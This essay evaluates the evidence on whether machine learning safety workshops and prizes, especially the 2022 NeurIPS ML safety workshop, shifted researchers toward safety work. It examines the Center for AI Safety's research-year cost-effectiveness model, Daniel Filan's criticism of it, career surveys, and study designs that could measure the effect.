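*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers, most of them academics. Of the 37 who had submitted a paper, 31 had written the broader impact statement without help from outside their team, and the vast majority had spent less than two hours on it. More than three-quarters believed that reviewers had ignored it. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," one respondent wrote. Another expected the statements to become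 a formality as authors looked to earlier papers for "inspiration". But some found the exercise valuable because it "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research".

Abuhamad and Rheault recruited respondents through social media, email lists and Slack channels, so the percentages are only a rough guide to what NeurIPS authors think. The survey is better evidence that the requirement made some people reflect and irritated others.

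According to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), the official guidance also let authors simply write that theoretical work had no foreseeable consequence for society. In 2020, the NeurIPS programme chairs sent only 13 of more than 9,000 submissions to ethics advisers. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that the conference rejected four of the 13 and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their statement or removed problematic data.

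The prediction about pro forma statements has partly come true. One paper template lets authors declare, in a stock sentence they may copy word for word, that none of the work's consequences need highlighting, so they can meet the requirement without thinking about it. *Tool-Genesis* (2026), a preprint about AI agents that create their own tools, still has the template's instructions where the statement should be, though one oversight is weak evidence about authors in general.

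The 2022 prize avoided some of these problems because it was optional and rewarded only adequate explanations. Abuhamad and Rheault had suggested a similar remedy two years earlier, an award for the best impact statements. The prize probably produced better explanations than a compulsory statement would have.

An author may write a good appendix without changing anything else, since they could finish the experiments first and add the explanation afterwards. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) later used an estimate of about 107 papers from separate teams. The average payment would have been about $470 if every team had tried for the $50,000, or about $2,300 if one in five had. That is generous pay for a weekend of writing, but far too little to support a new line of research. CAIS says only that the prize, together with the workshop's other influences, plausibly caused a small shift in what authors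 worked on later.

### Cause and effect

People who take part in safety workshops probably do more safety research in later years than other machine learning researchers, but the workshops may not be the cause. Growing interest in a subject leads people both to organise workshops on it and to publish on it afterwards.

When Neel Nanda announced the first mechanistic interpretability workshop, at ICML in 2024, he called it a "lagging indicator" of the field's growing legitimacy among academics. In other words, researchers had already made the subject respectable, and the workshop was one result. Nanda also thought the workshop was a good chance to build the field, so a workshop can both result from a field's growth and contribute to it.

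Suppose 20% of a workshop's authors publish on safety in the next two years, compared with 5% of all machine learning researchers. The workshop might have caused all of that difference or none of it, because people who answer a call about safety are already more interested in the subject. A fair comparison needs people who were equally interested but did not take part.

### The quality-adjusted research year

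The Center for AI Safety published what seems to be the only numerical estimate of a safety workshop's effect on later research. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is 2,000 hours of work, done now, on a subject as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, by a research scientist of average ability who is at peak productivity and remains in the AI profession. Work that differs on these factors counts for more or less.

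| Factor | Counts as 1 | Other values |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 40 hours a week for 50 weeks | In proportion to hours worked |
| Type of researcher | Research scientist | Professor 10; engineer or doctoral student 0.1 |
| Ability | Average for machine learning | Always 1 for these programmes |
| Relevance of the subject | Adversarial robustness | Trojans 10; power aversion 100 |
| Productivity | The researcher's peak | Lower early in a career |
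| Date of the research | Now | 20% less for each year of delay |
| Staying in AI | Certain to stay | The chance of still working in AI |

The number of research years that one participant produces is

Q = s × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) · r(t) · p(t) · d(t) · c(t) dt

Here, s is the type of researcher and a is ability. The other letters stand for factors that change over the 60 years after the programme: hours of labour (h), relevance (r), productivity (p), the discount for delay (d) and the chance of still working in AI (c). CAIS calculates Q for all participants with and without the programme, and the difference is the programme's benefit.

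Its simplest example is a programme that costs $100,000 and reaches 100 researchers of average ability, who each work for 60 years at full productivity, with no discount for delay. None of them would do anything relevant to safety without the programme, which gives each a 1% chance of working on adversarial robustness. Each therefore produces 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 research years on average, for a total of 60. At that rate, $1 million would buy 600 research years.

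With the discount, research done t years from now counts for 0.8ᵗ of its full value, so 60 years of steady work in the example programme would produce about 4.5 research years instead of 60.

CAIS justifies the discount by noting that new research fields often grow exponentially. A paper written when a field has three researchers can influence its direction far more than one written when it has 300. CAIS acknowledges the opposite view, that the most useful safety research will require more advanced models than exist now. Someone who holds that view would give later research more weight and get a much higher total for every programme.

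### What the 2022 workshop achieved, according to the model

The table gives the main results of the Center for AI Safety for programmes aimed at professional researchers.

| Programme | Cost | Research years | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML safety workshop, NeurIPS 2022 | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| The same workshop with smaller prizes (hypothetical) | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| ML Safety Social, NeurIPS 2022 | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
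| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| A talented scientist working on Trojans for a year (hypothetical) | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| A talented doctoral student working on Trojans for five years (hypothetical) | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The cheaper workshop had $75,000 less for prizes and produced 250 research years instead of 360. The extra $75,000 therefore added 110 research years, or about 1,500 per $1 million, compared with about 7,000 per $1 million for the first $35,000. That is only about a fifth as many per dollar, but still far more than paying a scientist directly would produce.

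This calculation leaves out the purpose of half the prizes. In the model, a larger budget helps by attracting more participants, and CAIS chose the relationship between money and participants partly by intuition. The model has no separate term for how much an author learns by writing about existential risk. The 110 research years are therefore an estimate of the value of attracting more participants, and provide almost no evidence about whether the explanations changed anyone's mind.

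CAIS also shows how its total for the workshop changed as it added factors. Counting participants alone, with the same 1% chance as in the simple example, gave 340 research years. Weighting them by type of researcher raised the total to 710, because many were professors. Adding CAIS's estimates of relevance raised it to 5,200. Allowing for productivity, departures from AI and the discount cut it to 360.

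The weights make the total very sensitive to a few people. A professor counts as ten scientists and research on Trojans is weighted tenfold, so one professor who left work irrelevant to safety to spend the rest of a career on Trojans would add roughly 10 × 10 × 4.5 = 450 research years, before any deduction for lower productivity or the chance of leaving AI. That is more than CAIS credits to the entire workshop. The estimate would therefore look low if even one professor made this switch, but the true benefit could be close to zero if nobody changed direction.

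### The guesses behind the result

CAIS asked people who had run such programmes what they believed participants would have studied with and without the event, then multiplied their answers by its own ratings of each subject's relevance. It did not observe whether participants changed what they worked on.

After the model's results appeared, its developers described the guesses for the 2022 workshop in more detail. The practitioners thought that, without the workshop, about 3% of the 107 papers would have been on subjects rated 100, 30% on subjects rated 10, 30% on subjects rated 1, and most of the rest on subjects rated 0.1. The developers reported an average relevance of 3.41, but these percentages give about 6.3, so the description must leave out part of the calculation.

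The practitioners then guessed how many papers the workshop would produce at each level of relevance. The authors treated papers on the most relevant subjects as entirely due to the workshop and gave the others a 30% chance of being due to it.

| Relevance | Expected papers | Share due to the workshop | Added relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 100% | 5.00 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 100% | 2.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 30% | 0.60 |
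| 1 | 4 | 30% | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 30% | 0.15 |
| Total | 6.3 | | 9.45 |

The last column is the product of the other three. Its total, divided by 107 papers, is about 0.09 per paper. This falls within the range the Center for AI Safety gives for the lasting effect of its programmes, a shift of about 0.05 to 0.1 in the relevance of participants' research. A shift of 0.09 is less than 3% of the average of 3.41.

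More than half of the added relevance comes from the first row, a 5% chance that an event produces a single paper on something like power aversion. If the practitioners had guessed 1%, the total would have fallen from 9.45 to 5.45. Nobody can reliably judge by intuition whether the chance is 5% or 1%.

The practitioners' guesses also bear on the charge of relabelling, because they imply that the workshop was responsible for about two papers (0.05 + 0.25 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.1). The practitioners knew these programmes well and had good reason to be optimistic. The case for the workshop therefore rests on small changes in what many people did over the following years.

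In discussing the Trojan Detection Challenge, CAIS points out that a small average shift might mean everyone changed their research very slightly or a few people changed it completely. The model gives the same total in both cases. The difference matters to the claim that open calls drew academics in, because only someone who makes a substantial change has entered the field.

### Daniel Filan's criticism

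Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, objected in a public comment that the results for the workshop and the social seemed to depend heavily on how many people they had "converted", and that the evaluation gave no source for those numbers. The evaluators replied with the practitioners' guesses, admitted that the process was far from perfect, and said they would rather survey participants before and after an event.

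They also defended the ranking of the programmes. They estimated that the effect on research differed between programmes by a factor of only about two. Cost per participant differed by a factor of about 20, and the average weight given to a participant by about seven. The social would therefore still be more cost-effective than the workshop if every estimate of the effect on research were too high by the same proportion.

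Filan was not persuaded. The ranking would have to change if workshops changed a hundred times as many people's research as socials did, or the reverse, and it was not obvious in advance that the two effects were so similar. Filan still had no strong sense of why the practitioners believed what they did, and thought a model like this could help CAIS turn its intuitions into decisions but gave outsiders little beyond those intuitions. Filan added that the spreadsheet and code were hard to follow, and that studying them more closely might have led to a different comment.

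Filan is right about the main issue, because the factor of two is itself one of the guesses and so cannot show that the guesses do not matter. The authors' defence holds for errors that affect every programme equally, but people who enjoyed a lively social might easily overrate it relative to a workshop held over video. The Center for AI Safety itself warns that two plausible views about relevance could lead to results that differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

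Another reader ran the published code and found that its estimate for the social was about half a research year per person, or 1,000 hours of an average scientist's time. The tenfold weight given to professors explains some of this, but the reader still found it surprising. The code also seemed to the reader to raise the relevance of attendees' research by about 25%, from 0.206 to 0.257, and to use a headcount of 400 in one part and about 310 in another.

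The model still has some value. CAIS published its assumptions and code, which let critics find the weak points, and called the analysis a starting point for discussion. The figure of 360 is best read as what CAIS would have to believe for the workshop to have been worth the money.

### Surveys and careers

The closest thing to independent evidence is a 2023 survey of 329 people who already worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving, the funder that ran the survey and was formerly called Open Philanthropy, reports the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Respondents were asked to name the four most important influences on their careers. University groups came first, with 82 mentions, followed by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours with 66 and effective altruism conferences with 38. The published table of common influences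 includes books, blogs and training programmes but no workshop at a machine learning conference. The least common entries have five mentions each, so a few people may have named such a workshop.

The survey is weak evidence that the workshops had little influence. Bergal writes that it mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, and the ML safety workshop took place in the last month of that period. Coefficient Giving found many respondents through organisations that recruit people into the field, which would favour those organisations' programmes. The survey also did not set out to sample academics. A computer vision professor who attended a workshop and moved one student onto a safety project would probably not have received the questionnaire.

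Bergal also collected accounts from people who now do or support safety work, and none of the published accounts credits an open call at a machine learning conference. Nanda's influences included online fiction, a university group, a conversation with 80,000 Hours and a year of internships. Nanda then joined Anthropic and organised the interpretability workshop some years later. This order of events is consistent with the "lagging indicator" remark, but Bergal chose the examples and one career is weak evidence.

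Bergal thinks events often work by letting newcomers talk to more experienced people, ideally one to one, and lists FAR.AI's Alignment Workshops among the successful ones. Coefficient Giving funds FAR.AI's events, so it is not neutral. But if conversation is what changes careers, an open call has its effect mainly through the conversations people have on the day of the workshop. An author who uploads a paper and a recorded talk to an online workshop may have very few of them.

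Some other programmes have followed up their participants. Sam Holton, for example, analysed tracking data from AI Safety Camp, where teams work on safety projects. Holton trusted the data from the fourth to sixth camps more, because those camps were recent, virtual and similar in format, and hoped to repeat the analysis with the much larger eighth camp. Following up participants is easier for a camp than for a workshop, because a camp selects its participants and works with them for longer. Workshop organisers do have the advantage of a public list of authors.

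### Papers that began at the workshops

A few workshop papers clearly continued to attract attention after the workshops, such as Krueger's 2019 paper on hidden incentives, the proposal for self-destructing models and *Ignore Previous Prompt*. These cases are better evidence that workshops spread ideas than that they recruit people. Krueger had already helped organise an alignment workshop in 2017. The other papers might have appeared elsewhere without the workshops, as many of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 did. Identifying a paper that began at a workshop would require its authors to say how they got the idea, for example from a conversation at a poster. No collection of such accounts seems to exist.

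Some reviewers for Safe Machine Learning later organised workshops themselves. But at least one, Nicholas Carlini, was already well known for attacks on neural networks, so an existing interest may explain both the reviewing and the organising.

### The missing comparison

In a footnote to its own evaluation, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) proposed a better method, comparing participants' research records before and after a programme with those of a control group. There seems to be no published study of this kind for any of the workshops, and CAIS does not appear to have followed up the 2022 authors.

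Let A₀ and A₁ be the share of participants who publish on safety in the two years before and after a workshop, and B₀ and B₁ the same shares for the control group. The workshop's estimated effect is (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀). If the participants' share rises from 10% to 16% while the control group's rises from 10% to 14%, the estimated effect is two percentage points. The other four points of the participants' increase are attributed to the general growth of interest in safety.

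To measure the effect of an open call, a researcher would need to compare people who submitted papers with people who wrote similar papers but never submitted, matching the two groups on their earlier publications. Comparing accepted authors with narrowly rejected ones would measure the effect of taking part in the workshop, but not the effect of the call, because both groups answered it. That comparison would have the advantage that both groups had shown the same interest, but organisers would need to share their lists of rejected papers in confidence.

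Most of the other data already exists. Markus and colleagues used Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, to retrieve the publication history of every author in their collection and classify each author's field. A similar method could identify authors who had published nothing on safety before a workshop. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) provides a dataset of all 1,898 impact statements from NeurIPS 2020, so a researcher could check whether authors who wrote about risks in detail went on to study them.

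Small sample size is a more serious obstacle. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 12%, at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 3,800 authors in each group. A workshop with 100 papers and four authors per paper has only 400. That is enough to detect a doubling from 10% to 20%, which requires about 200 authors per group, but CAIS assumed a far smaller shift. A researcher would have to combine many workshops, ideally including those from 2024 onwards, which have more papers.

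Organisers could also make the existing numbers more informative by asking authors at submission whether they had worked on safety before, whether they had started the paper because of the call, and where else they had sent it. The answers would show how many of the papers came from newcomers and how many authors had a finished paper before the call appeared, though they would not measure later careers.
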